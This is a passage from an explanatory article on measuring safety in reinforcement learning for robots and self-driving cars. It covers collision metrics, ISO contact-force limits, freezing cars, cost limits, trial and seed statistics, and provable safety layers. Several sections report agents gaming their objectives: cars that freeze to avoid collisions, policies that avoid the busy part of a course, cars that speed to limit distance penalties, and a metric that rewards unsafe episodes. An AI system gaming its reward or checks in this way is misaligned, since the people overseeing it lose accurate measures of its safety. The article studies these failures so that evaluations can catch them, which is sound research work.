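A robot that never touches anything has an SFPL score of 1, and one that scrapes along walls for half its route scores 0.5. Li and colleagues compared SFPL with a plain collision count on four recorded drives. One drive had many more collisions than a second because the robot kept bumping into the same obstacle, but the two had similar SFPL scores, and Li and colleagues judged the one with more collisions slightly safer. The other two drives had about as few collisions as the second but worse SFPL scores, because the robot slid along obstacles.

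They also used SFPL to test navigation policies on a real robot, which has to approach five blocks in a small arena in a fixed order. The policies came from five methods of preparing a simulated robot for the real world, and the arena had three levels of difficulty. The robot reached every block in all fifteen combinations of method and difficulty, a success rate of 100%. The SFPL scores ranged from 0.84 down to 0.49, so in the worst case the robot was touching an obstacle for about half of its route. Each score comes from only two trials, but the success rate clearly did not reflect this contact.

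The simulated scores could also mislead. Li and colleagues trained one policy in a simulator with realistic friction and sensor errors and another in a simulator with neither:

| Simulator used for training | SFPL in simulation | SFPL on the real robot | Blocks reached by the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without realistic friction and sensor errors | 0.85 | 0.38 | 90% |
| With both | 0.80 | 0.51 | 100% |

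The policy that looked safer in simulation was less safe on the real robot. The simulated violations in earlier sections may also not predict safety on real robots, because a policy's collision count depends partly on the simulator.

SFPL has its own blind spots, which three invented drives of 10 metres illustrate.

| Drive | Collisions | SFPL |
|---|---|---|
| Slides along a wall for 3 metres | 1 | 0.70 |
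| Brushes six chairs, with 5 cm of contact each time | 6 | 0.97 |
| Runs into someone's shin at full speed, with 5 cm of contact | 1 | 0.995 |

SFPL gives the best rank to the drive that hurts someone. A robot that pins a person against a wall and stops scores even better, because it covers no distance while in contact and the formula ignores the time spent in contact. SFPL works well for scrapes against furniture, which is roughly what Li and colleagues' arena contains. A measure of collisions with people also has to include how hard the robot hits.

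### How hard is too hard?

Factories have dealt with this question for years because some industrial robots work next to people without a fence. Safety standards for these robots allow for occasional contact but limit how hard it can be. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, the current international standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, limits both force and pressure. The force limits matter mostly for contact over a large area, such as a push from the robot's arm, while the pressure limits matter for sharp edges, which can injure with little force.

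The standard also distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot pushes a part of the body that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps a hand or another part of the body that cannot get out. The duration hardly mattered when the robot in the previous section leaned against a wall for forty steps, but it would matter a great deal if a hand were between the robot and the wall.

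These limits first appeared in 2016 in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. The revised ISO 10218 has since absorbed it, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, from the automation trade association A3, describes the experiments behind the limits. Researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 people to measure the force and pressure at which pain begins in 29 areas of the body, which led to a separate maximum for each area.

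A reinforcement learning researcher could borrow this approach by dividing the force of each contact by the limit for that body part and type of contact. Suppose one robot touches people nine times, always at 20% of the limit, and another touches someone once, at 150%. The second robot has fewer collisions, but the first ranks better when the researcher counts only contacts over the limit, and most people would probably agree with that ranking.

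Judging collisions by contact force would take more work than counting them, because a simulator's forces are only as accurate as its model of skin, padding and metal. Someone would have to measure the forces on hardware. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) describes how to do this and how to design and calibrate the instruments. The thresholds may also change. *Collaborative Safety*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a new international document on biomechanical thresholds, with work starting in June 2025.

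These documents don't cover a robot that brings coffee to someone at home. ISO (2016) restricted the older specification to industrial robots, but said the safety principles could be useful elsewhere. The 2025 standard is also for industrial applications, and ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes medical uses and the healthcare of a person. Contact limits don't help with spills either, because scalding coffee burns people with almost no force. A severity scale for spills would have to start from the temperature, amount and chemical involved.

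When a robot has no collisions, distance can replace force as a measure. In the 25 real trials with the cup, the closest distance between Liu and colleagues' robot and the person averaged 18.5 cm. This is more informative than a count of zero collisions, because it distinguishes a robot that keeps its distance from one that was lucky 25 times. However, a motion capture system tracked the person precisely, and Liu and colleagues list this need for near-perfect perception among the limitations of their method.

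### Safety costs for general robot policies

Liu and colleagues' robot performs one task. Many researchers have since turned to vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a plain-language instruction and produce the robot's movements. One VLA model can carry out many tasks, so its evaluators have to count many kinds of accident.

SafeVLA, a well-known method for making vision-language-action models safer, uses constrained reinforcement learning. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains that each safety constraint in SafeVLA has its own cost and limit. A designer could therefore allow some scrapes against furniture but almost no contact with people. With a single limit on the total cost, the robot could offset more contact with people by scraping furniture less.

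*VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training usually makes safety a soft objective, so the robot's behaviour depends on what the model outputs. It proposes a layer that needs no further training and enforces explicit constraints while the robot is working. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) uses ATACOM in a similar role. The general model proposes an action, and ATACOM changes it if necessary before the robot moves. Like a cost function, such a layer misses whatever its designers left out. If they left out the tilt of a cup, for example, the robot may keep a safe distance from someone and still spill coffee on them.

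Other systems use a model to estimate the cost. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot policy inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera will see after each action. The cost is the model's predicted collision risk, so the robot can practise without hitting anything real. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model to score the safety of what the camera sees, so people don't have to label every dangerous step. In both systems, the cost is an estimate rather than a count of accidents. If the scoring model fails to detect a puddle on the floor, the robot gets no signal that it has spilled something.

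*ShieldVLA* reports safety and task success separately. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, its cumulative safety cost was 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 0.13 higher. Separate numbers are better than a merged score because they let readers see that the robot did not become safer by doing less. But a cumulative cost can still combine very different events. Suppose a robot scrapes shelves 100 times and knocks into a person twice, and each event adds 1 to the total. If a new training method prevents 58 of the scrapes and neither of the knocks, the total falls from 102 to 44, which is also a 57% reduction.

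## Can an agent score well on safety without being safe or useful?

A robot that never leaves its charger has no collisions, no spills and a cost rate of zero. It gets a perfect score on every safety measure in the previous sections except the few that also count finished jobs. Researchers who train self-driving cars have met a milder version of this problem, in which a car can avoid many collisions by waiting at a junction until the test ends.

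### Cars that wait too long

Cao and Yun (2022), in *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving*, put a number on this. Their simulated car had 13 seconds to get through a roundabout or turn left at an intersection. A drive could end in a collision, an arrival or neither, and they called the last outcome freezing:

> freezing rate = 100% − collision rate − success rate

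They compared DQN, PPO and A2C, another standard algorithm, with their own attention-DQN, whose neural network learns which nearby vehicles matter most. Each algorithm had 10,000 test drives per junction. These are the results for the roundabout, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Algorithm | Collides | Arrives | Freezes | Collisions per 100 arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 7.20% | 46.35% | 46.45% | 16 |
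| Attention-DQN | 12.80% | 83.92% | 3.28% | 15 |
| DQN | 14.70% | 33.99% | 51.31% | 43 |
| PPO | 20.47% | 74.42% | 5.11% | 28 |

A2C has by far the lowest collision rate, but it fails to arrive in more than half of its drives. Per arrival, it is no safer than attention-DQN. DQN also looks safer than PPO by collision rate, but it has many more collisions per arrival. In one DQN drive that Cao and Yun describe, the car waited at the entrance when it could have entered safely, and went only when the roundabout was empty and time had almost run out.

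The freezing rate counts all remaining drives, including those in which waiting was right. Other vehicles in the simulation sometimes crashed into each other and blocked the road. At the intersection, attention-DQN reduced collisions from DQN's 56.88% to 14.57%, but freezing rose from 13.89% to 32.85%. Cao and Yun noticed that the car without attention drove into the wrecks while the car with attention stopped, so part of the increase in freezing came from better driving.

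If the car really starts 125 metres from the roundabout, as Cao and Yun describe, and has to get 10 metres past its exit, it must average more than 37 km/h, including any wait for a gap, to finish within the time limit. A limit that tight would count some careful human drivers as frozen.

A stopped car can itself be dangerous. Cao and Yun warn that it can cause a series of rear-end collisions. A driver who sees a gap in traffic may accelerate into the car in front, expecting it to move. A car that stops halfway across a junction is in the path of crossing traffic. The collision rate includes only crashes that involve the learning car, so it leaves out a pile-up further back.

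More recent results show much less freezing. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to turn left, turn right and go straight at an intersection without traffic lights. They used the same formula, but no algorithm froze in more than 2.6% of its drives on any task. Their own algorithm, ARSAC, collided in 1.6% of drives on average and froze in 0.5%.

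Among the four established algorithms tested, those that collided less froze slightly more. CPO collided in 25.9% of drives and froze in 0.1%, while SAC-Lag, which uses an adaptive penalty, collided in 12.6% and froze in 1.7%. Even if every extra freeze replaced a collision, freezing would explain only 1.6 of the 13.3 percentage points between their collision rates.

The test conditions probably explain much of the difference from 2022. Leng and colleagues allowed 25 seconds per drive, and their reward subtracts the squared distance to the destination at every step, so an agent keeps losing reward while it waits. They describe freezing as a problem for traffic flow and don't discuss it as a hazard.

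### What the cost signal leaves out

A robot can also be active, useful and dangerous while its recorded cost stays at zero. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues placed one vase on the sparse goal courses and one pillar on the sparse pushing courses, and the robot can hit either without adding to its cost. An agent that breaks the vase in every episode but avoids the hazards has a perfect safety record on the sparse goal courses. On the crowded goal courses, where vases count, breaking them would add to its cost.

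Those omissions are deliberate and easy to spot, but omissions in a cost formula can be harder to notice. Leng and colleagues calculate cost by predicting where the car and its neighbours will be over the next few moments. If the predicted outlines overlap, the formula adds a cost proportional to the car's current speed. A car standing still in front of an oncoming truck therefore has a cost of zero. The formula also divides the total by the number of nearby vehicles, so a predicted crash with one vehicle adds a tenth as much cost when ten vehicles are nearby as when there is only one.

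These gaps don't undermine the collision rates that Leng and colleagues report, because those rates are based on actual collisions in the test drives. The researchers also counted leaving the road as a collision, which the cost formula doesn't cover. If they had reported the average cost as their safety result instead, readers couldn't have noticed these problems.

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 set of small test environments by Leike, Martic and colleagues, builds this separation into the test. As Ray and colleagues describe it, a reward function that the agent can observe encodes the objective, and a hidden performance function evaluates whether the agent achieves it safely. Applied to the free vase, the idea might look like this, with invented numbers and a hidden penalty of 5 points per broken vase:

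| Agent | Goals reached | Vases broken | Reward the agent receives | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| Second | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The first agent's reward is the same whether or not the vases break, so training doesn't teach it to avoid breaking them. The researcher can see this problem only in the last column.

A hidden function works well for research because the designers planted the hazard and know what to look for, but it can't catch a hazard that nobody thought of. It also stops being an independent test if a team keeps adjusting its algorithm until the hidden score improves, because those adjustments give the agent information about the hidden function.

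### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning say that it moves the problem of specifying what we want without solving it. If designers can't write a reward function without loopholes, the critics see no reason to expect them to do better with a cost function. Ray and colleagues reply, in part, that a rule against striking people is useful whatever the robot's job is.

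They also argue that existing methods for learning a reward function from human judgements can learn a cost function too, so nobody has to write every prohibition by hand. They expect that separating what the agent should do from what it shouldn't will make learning easier, because the algorithm will have a narrower set of behaviours to search.

Ray and colleagues describe the claims about easier learning and transfer as conjectures and don't test them in their experiments. They suggest that future work could test them by training an agent under a set of safety rules, giving it a new task under the same rules, and checking whether it still follows the rules or forgets them while learning the new task.

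The reply is plausible for simple prohibitions, but the wording of a prohibition transfers to a new job more easily than its cost function does. A delivery robot's designer might record a cost for any contact with a person. A robot that helps patients out of bed can't do its job under that rule, so its designer has to distinguish helpful contact from harmful contact, which is much harder to specify. Doing nothing also satisfies almost any list of prohibitions in almost any job, which is reason enough to pair a cost function with a measure of task performance.

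### What a limit of 25 permits

Even with a complete cost function, the designer must still decide how much cost is acceptable. Safety Gym doesn't prescribe a limit, and the familiar limit of 25 per episode is the one Ray and colleagues chose for their own experiments.

Over 1,000 episodes, that limit permits 25,000 unsafe steps, which could be long contacts or thousands of separate collisions. The number of unsafe events may be higher than 25,000, because a robot that touches a vase and a moving object while standing in a hazard adds only 1 to its cost in that step.

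Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that the limit should be zero, not positive, where a violation would be catastrophic. For example, they consider any collision unacceptable for a robot near people. They accept a positive limit for battery use or wear, which a robot can't avoid and an owner can budget for.

Their second objection is that researchers end up setting the violation limit to suit the algorithm. According to Wagner and colleagues, the number of violations an algorithm needs to make progress varies from about 17 per episode on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on tasks with a speed limit. A designer who raises the violation limit until the robot starts learning finds out something about the algorithm, but very little about how many violations bystanders should tolerate.

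A limit of zero also has a problem, because some tasks have no useful policy without risk. The delivery robot in the lobby example had a 1% chance of a collision even on its careful route, so a strict limit of zero would keep it in its dock. Wagner and colleagues' argument is strongest where a useful policy without risk exists but the algorithm has failed to find it.

### What near-zero violations cost in reward

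Wagner and colleagues suggest why algorithms with a zero limit often become useless. Suppose a robot can enter a room and, once inside, choose between a safe action and a dangerous one. It would get the most reward by entering and acting safely. But an untrained robot sometimes picks the dangerous action, so every visit carries a risk, and the quickest way to reduce that risk is to visit less often. Wagner and colleagues prove for a small example of this kind that CPO never becomes more likely to enter than it was at the start, even after the danger inside has almost gone.

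Adaptive penalties have a different weakness. Cost can't fall below zero, so if the cost limit is zero, the penalty can only rise or stay the same. An agent that incurs high costs early in training keeps the resulting penalty permanently.

SB-TRPO, Wagner and colleagues' own algorithm, requires a smaller cost reduction at each update. It estimates the largest reduction that one small policy change could achieve, requires a fixed share of it (75% in the main experiments), and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. If the cost is 40 and one update could lower it by at most 8, SB-TRPO looks for the update that earns the most reward among those that lower the cost by at least 6. In the example with the room, this leaves some freedom to make the dangerous action rarer without giving up on the room.

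SB-TRPO was compared with ten other algorithms, all with a cost limit of zero, on seven tasks in Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps with five seeds. The table shows results for the crowded goal course with the Point robot. A clean episode is one with no cost. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO, and CUP corrects each update to bring it back towards the limit.

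| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

SB-TRPO has a third of CUP's reward and about a sixth of its cost. The experiment didn't include an unconstrained algorithm, so the full loss of reward from safety constraints could be larger. The two algorithms with the most clean episodes have negative rewards, which on this course usually means that the robot moved away from its goals. In videos of the same task with the Car robot, Wagner and colleagues saw CPO and C-TRPO avoid the busy part of the course altogether. These algorithms behave like the frozen cars, and a table with only the last two columns would rank them first.

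SB-TRPO doesn't eliminate violations either. At least 98% of its episodes were free of violations on the circle task and the two speed-limit tasks, but only 66% to 79% were on the goal and pushing tasks. Its average cost of 18 in the table is well under the usual limit of 25, but 32% of those episodes contained a violation, so the episodes with violations must have had an average cost of about 56. Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards when the finished policy is in use.

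Their method also keeps a little of what they criticise, because the designer of a real robot would still have to tune a number and then count the violations. In theory, any required share below 100% eventually leads to the lowest possible cost and the best reward at that cost, at least in problems with finitely many states and actions. In the experiments, a higher share produced safer policies and a lower one produced more reward. The results also depended on other settings. On the Car robot's goal course, with the share still at 75%, changing how the method estimated the value of each action raised the average reward from clean episodes from 1.4 to 5.9 but cut the proportion of clean episodes from 66% to 40%.

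### When the measure becomes the target

Since constrained algorithms get no credit for staying far below a limit, a looser limit may simply invite more violations. Wagner and colleagues tested what happens when the limit rises from 0 to 15. Their clearest result comes from a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit (RCPO is another algorithm with an adaptive penalty):

| Algorithm | Clean episodes, limit 0 | Clean episodes, limit 15 |
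|---|---|---|
| CPO | 99% | 0.1% |
| C-TRPO | 97% | 0.9% |
| RCPO | 67% | 0% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 0% |

With an allowance of 15, the robots broke the speed limit in almost every episode. A designer who intended the allowance to cover rare accidents would have got a robot that routinely speeds.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that on easier tasks the higher limit made the algorithms much less safe without substantially improving reward. On the circle task, that fits the results for TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, but not for CPO and C-TRPO, which had been nearly useless under the zero limit. With every unsafe episode counted as zero, the higher limit raised CPO's average reward from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11, although their shares of safe episodes fell to 54% and 69%.

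The measure in that comparison, which Wagner and colleagues call safe reward, has a loophole of its own:

> safe reward = average return over all episodes, with the return of any unsafe episode replaced by 0

Replacing the return of an unsafe episode with 0 works as intended while returns are positive. If the return is negative, 0 is an improvement, so a poor policy can raise its score by being unsafe. On the swimming robot, CPO with a limit of 0 was clean in 99% of episodes and had a safe reward of −3.8, while TRPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 15 was never clean and so had a safe reward of 0. Ranking or training algorithms on safe reward alone would favour the second policy. Wagner and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting the share of clean episodes, and by marking a value as best on one measure only if the method does reasonably well on the other.

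Agents can exploit rewards in the same way, even when the rewards include a penalty for collisions. In Leng and colleagues' left-turn task, a car has to find a gap in fast oncoming traffic. To get the car across the junction, the reward deducts points for distance at every step until it arrives. They report that the established algorithms, which were bad at finding gaps, drove faster to limit these losses. Plain SAC averaged 12.3 metres per second (about 44 km/h), above the intended 9, and collided in 20.4% of left turns. ARSAC averaged 8.5 metres per second and collided in 2.8%.

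## How many trials does a safety claim need?

Liu and colleagues tested a cup-carrying robot in 25 real trials without a collision. A robot that collides on 1% of its trips would have a 78% chance of achieving the same result (0.99^25 ≈ 0.78). So 25 clean trials are weak evidence that a robot collides on fewer than 1% of its trips.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the true collision rate is *p* and the trials are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate is:

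> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
>
> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean trials | Highest collision rate they can't exclude |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same formula and a shortcut, 3 ÷ *n*, which is close enough when *n* is large. Showing that the rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. At three minutes per trial, 299 trials take about 15 hours and 2,995 take about 150 hours.

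A related calculation applies when some trials fail. The cup-carrying robot spilled in 1 of its 25 trials, which gives a 95% interval for its true spill rate of about 0.1% to 20%.

Each failure also increases the number of episodes needed to meet a given standard. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying finished policies, requires about 45 episodes without a failure to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. By the same arithmetic, one failure raises the requirement to 77 episodes and two raise it to 105. A policy with a true failure rate of 4% would need roughly 900 episodes, because 4% is hard to tell from 5%.

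A rule that requires zero collisions is therefore incomplete unless it also sets the number of trials. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a set of checks for robot policies before deployment, includes a zero-collision rule. A policy that collides in 1% of trials would pass this rule 78% of the time with 25 trials, but less than 1% of the time with 500, so a company that wants to pass has a reason to test less. A rule that capped the upper limit in the table would reverse this incentive, since a short test could never pass it.

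These calculations assume that trials are independent, but robot trials often aren't. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) tested two shirt-folding policies 25 times each, five times from each of five starting positions. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If the starting position completely decided the outcome, 25 clean runs would provide no more evidence than five, which isn't enough to rule out a 45% failure rate across all possible starting positions.

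The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. One of the shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of the positions. After someone reorganised the lab, it failed all eight runs from those positions.

### Why average reward needs fewer trials

Suppose an agent's return averages 20 per episode, with a standard deviation of about 4. After 25 episodes, the measured average will typically be off by 4 ÷ √25 = 0.8, or 4% of its value. A collision rate of 1% takes far more episodes to measure this precisely. If an episode counts as 1 when the agent collides and 0 when it doesn't, the standard deviation is about 0.1, ten times the rate itself. Reducing the typical error to 4% of the rate would take about 62,000 episodes.

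Fortunately, few decisions need that much precision. An evaluator may only want to know which of two algorithms collides less. The standard approximation for the number of trials per algorithm is:

> *n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equally safe algorithms (a two-sided 5% test) and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the given size (80% power). By the formula, distinguishing a collision rate of 1% from one of 2% takes 7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 trials per algorithm. Distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes only about 356, according to *Physical AI*.

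Robotics experiments are usually much smaller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, reports that a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 trials per task, policy and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation. The team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". It runs more trials than is usual in the field, but even 200 trials without a collision can't exclude a collision rate of 1.5%.

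A small test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues shows how little a few collisions can tell us. They had three policies flip a pancake and put it on a plate, and counted collisions as well as successes:

| Policy | Runs | Successes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| B | 17 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 23 | 4 | 0 |

The two collisions are weak evidence that policy B is more dangerous than the others. If they fell at random among these 58 runs, both would belong to the same policy about a third of the time. Even with success rates of 83% for A and 65% for B, Kress-Gazit and colleagues estimate an 11% probability that B is actually better than A.

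Larger tests also cause more collisions. If two algorithms have collision rates of 1% and 2%, running 2,300 trials of each would produce about 69 collisions in total. No one should run that experiment with people in the room, so an evaluator needs padded dummies, a simulator or a measure that requires fewer trials.

The closest distance between robot and person is one such measure, because every trial provides a reading. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops a way to compare robot policies on measures richer than success or failure, partly to reduce the number of trials. Distance is only a proxy for collisions, so a robot that usually keeps half a metre away could have an excellent average even if it fails completely when someone kneels.

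Simulation can replace some hardware trials if it predicts their results well. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that pairs real and simulated trials and uses the real ones to correct the simulator's bias. The method needs up to a quarter fewer hardware trials when the paired results agree closely, but no fewer when they are nearly unrelated.

### Stopping, restarting and picking the best

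The formulas also assume that the evaluator decides how many trials to run before seeing any results. Suppose a robot that collides in 5% of trials has a collision during a 25-trial test. The team blames a loose cable, discards the results and starts again. A single test has a 28% chance of showing no collisions, but a team that allows itself three attempts has a 62% chance of getting at least one such test. If the team did repair something, a new test is reasonable, but the report should mention the old one.

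Comparisons have a similar problem. When two algorithms perform equally well, an evaluator who tests for a difference five times during an experiment and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of wrongly finding one, instead of 5%. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) point out that adding trials to an inconclusive experiment and repeating an ordinary test also raises the chance of a false result.

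An alternative called STEP lets an evaluator check the results after every trial. The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of a false result. STEP spreads that chance over the whole experiment, so 5% over 500 trials allows 0.01 percentage points per trial. It then calculates how far apart the two policies' success counts must be at each point for the evaluator to stop.

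When one towel-folding policy succeeded 56% of the time and another 92%, STEP reached a decision after about 20 trials of each. With success rates of 59% and 68%, it had not reached a decision after 100 trials of each. Snyder and colleagues estimate that, if those were the true rates, a confident answer would require allowing up to 500 trials.

The STEP paper's closest example to a comparison of collision rates is a simulated block-stacking task in which one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time. STEP needed 225 trials of each policy to distinguish them, with a 1% chance of a false result. Two older sequential methods needed 329 and 417.

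Choosing the best checkpoint causes bias even if nobody stops early. Suppose a training run produces 20 checkpoints, each with a true collision rate of 12%, and the team tests each one in 25 episodes. Each checkpoint has a 4% chance of completing its test without a collision, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 57%. If the team picks that checkpoint and reports its 25 collision-free episodes, readers will conclude that its collision rate is at most 11.3%, when it is 12%.

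The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of episodes and test it on another, as Xie and Liu did in their intersection experiment. A team can also avoid the choice by always testing the last checkpoint. Selecting by reward doesn't remove the problem if collisions reduce the reward, because a checkpoint that avoided them by luck will also get a higher reward.

### Episodes test a policy, seeds test an algorithm

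Running more episodes shows how safe one trained policy is, but not how safe a new policy trained with the same algorithm would be. This matters to anyone who wants to use the algorithm on a new robot or retrain the policy every month.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) tests both kinds of variation by training each algorithm with ten seeds and running every resulting policy for 1,000 episodes. The paper's algorithm, PS2-RL, had no violations in 10,000 episodes on each of the two main tasks. For a single policy, 1,000 clean episodes rule out a violation rate above 0.3%. But without PS2-RL's mathematical proof, ten clean seeds can't rule out that up to 26% of training runs produce an unsafe policy. Ruling out a rate of 5% would take 59 clean seeds.

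Training with 59 seeds would be impractical on hardware but may be feasible in simulation. A full training run of PPO on CRAX's robot arm task takes 13 minutes, so 59 runs would take about 13 hours.

The distinction also matters for Xie and Liu's results, in which DQN had 79 collisions in 20,000 drives and FVI had 20. If all the drives were independent, chance would almost never produce a gap this large. But the drives came from only five training runs per algorithm. If one DQN run caused 65 of the 79 collisions, the other four had 14 between them, a slightly lower rate than FVI's. Another five runs could then reverse the order. Collision counts for each run would show whether a few runs caused most of the collisions.

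In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings but different random seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups looked as if they came from different algorithms.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how many seeds their CRAX benchmark needs. They trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on all eight tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final scores, using different numbers of seeds. These are the averages over tasks, algorithms and both reward and cost:

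| Seeds | Interval around the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | ± 90% |
| 3 | ± 40% |
| 5 | ± 22% |

With ten seeds, the interval was about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest, where an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful. Beyond ten seeds, the interval narrowed only slowly.

A narrow interval can also occur by chance. On two tasks, the intervals were narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A researcher who had only the three-seed results could not have detected this.

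Tomilin and colleagues evaluated each final policy in 128 episodes. That is reasonable for estimating an average cost near 25, because many episodes contribute to it. But a serious accident that happens once in 1,000 episodes would not appear in such a test about 88% of the time.

### An average that can leave out the unsafe seed

Researchers need a way to summarise results from several seeds. Suppose nine seeds reach a return of 20 and the tenth fails to learn and gets 0. The mean is 18, although no seed scored 18. The median is 20, but it depends only on the middle one or two results, so it varies more than necessary from one set of seeds to the next.

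*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends the interquartile mean (IQM) as a compromise. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. With ten seeds, common software drops the two lowest and two highest results and averages the other six. In the example, the IQM is 20.

The interquartile mean (IQM) is a sensible summary of return, because researchers usually want to know how well an algorithm typically learns, and a team that gets a failed run will notice its low return and train again. But the IQM can hide safety failures. If two of ten seeds collide in every episode and the other eight never collide, the IQM of the collision rate is zero, because it discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. An unsafe policy can also have a good return, so the team may not notice the problem until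 the policy hurts someone.

Yun and colleagues report the interquartile mean (IQM) across seeds, but next to it they give the share of safe episodes over all seeds and the worst violation. In one task, a simulated drone follows a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a ceiling it must not cross. In the other, a small vehicle follows a winding path that leaves the lane it must stay in.

| Algorithm and task | Safe episodes, all seeds | Safe episodes, IQM | Worst violation |
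|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, drone | 70.0% | 83.3% | 2.41 m |
| SAC with a high penalty, drone | 99.9% | 100% | 0.004 m |
| CPO, vehicle | 64.2% | 73.7% | 76.94 m |
| SAC-Lag, vehicle | 30.0% | 16.7% | 1.03 m |

CPO's results with the drone could be explained by seven seeds that were safe in every episode and three that were safe in none. The overall share would then be 70%. The IQM would drop two of the unsafe seeds and two of the safe ones, leaving one unsafe seed and five safe ones, which gives 83.3%. With only two unsafe seeds, the IQM would have been 100%. The IQM can also make an algorithm look worse, as it does for SAC-Lag, because it drops the safest seeds too.

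The last column shows the size of the worst violation, which neither percentage captures. With the vehicle, CPO was safe about twice as often as SAC-Lag, but in its worst violation the vehicle ended up 77 metres outside its lane. With the drone, SAC with a high penalty broke the rule in about ten of 10,000 episodes, never by more than 4 millimetres. A slightly lower ceiling in training might have prevented these violations. The worst violation tends to grow with the number of episodes, so comparing it is fair only between algorithms tested on the same number of episodes.

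### What a proof adds

However many trials a robot passes, there is always some failure rate that they can't exclude. A proof can exclude failure altogether, provided that its assumptions hold. Yun and colleagues proved such a result for PS2-RL, and the method works in three steps:

- They find a small set of states, such as hovering well below the ceiling, in which a simple controller provably keeps the robot safe.
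- They train a backup policy to bring the robot into that set quickly without breaking a rule on the way.
- Whenever the main policy proposes an action, a final layer simulates the backup policy and, if necessary, changes the action as little as possible so that a safe return remains available.

The layer simulates the backup policy's path from the robot's current state, so the backup policy needs no proof. The main policy can be anything, even an untrained network, so the guarantee holds for every seed and checkpoint. No practical number of test episodes could establish that. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from the trained drone policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to zero.

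The proof requires several assumptions:

- The designer knows exactly how the robot responds to commands, with no random disturbances.
- The robot starts in a state from which the backup policy can reach the safe set in time.
- The controller updates its commands often enough, and checks enough points along the backup path, to avoid missing a violation between them.
- The rule itself is complete. A drone that provably stays below the ceiling can still fly into a person.

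Such details matter even for methods classed as provably safe. Yun and colleagues put model predictive shielding, a competing method that also keeps a recovery policy ready, in that class. But in their test, where the controller acted at fixed intervals, it kept the vehicle in its lane in only 97.8% of episodes. The other 2.2% amount to about 220 violations in 10,000 episodes, the worst of them 67 centimetres.

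Yun and colleagues haven't yet tested PS2-RL on hardware, and they leave uncertain dynamics and perception errors to future work. They ran the 10,000 clean episodes in a simulator that follows the same equations as the proof. The episodes are therefore a good check for programming mistakes but little evidence of how PS2-RL would handle a gust of wind or a faulty altitude sensor. To rule out a 1% violation rate under those conditions, a team would still need 299 clean flights with a real drone.

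## Should safety and performance carry equal weight?

Suppose an evaluator has run enough trials to know every algorithm's return and cost almost exactly. She still has to decide which algorithm is best, and the one that earns the most often does the most harm. Researchers combine the two measures in four main ways:

- A weighted sum multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results.
- A safety threshold puts every algorithm that breaks a limit below those that keep it, and ranks the compliant ones by performance.
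- Pareto dominance ranks one algorithm above another only if it is better on one measure and no worse on the other.
- A joint event, such as the one behind the safe success rate, counts episodes in which the agent both did its job and stayed safe.

Equal weight sounds like a weighted sum with the same weight on both measures, but that turns out to be a surprisingly empty instruction.

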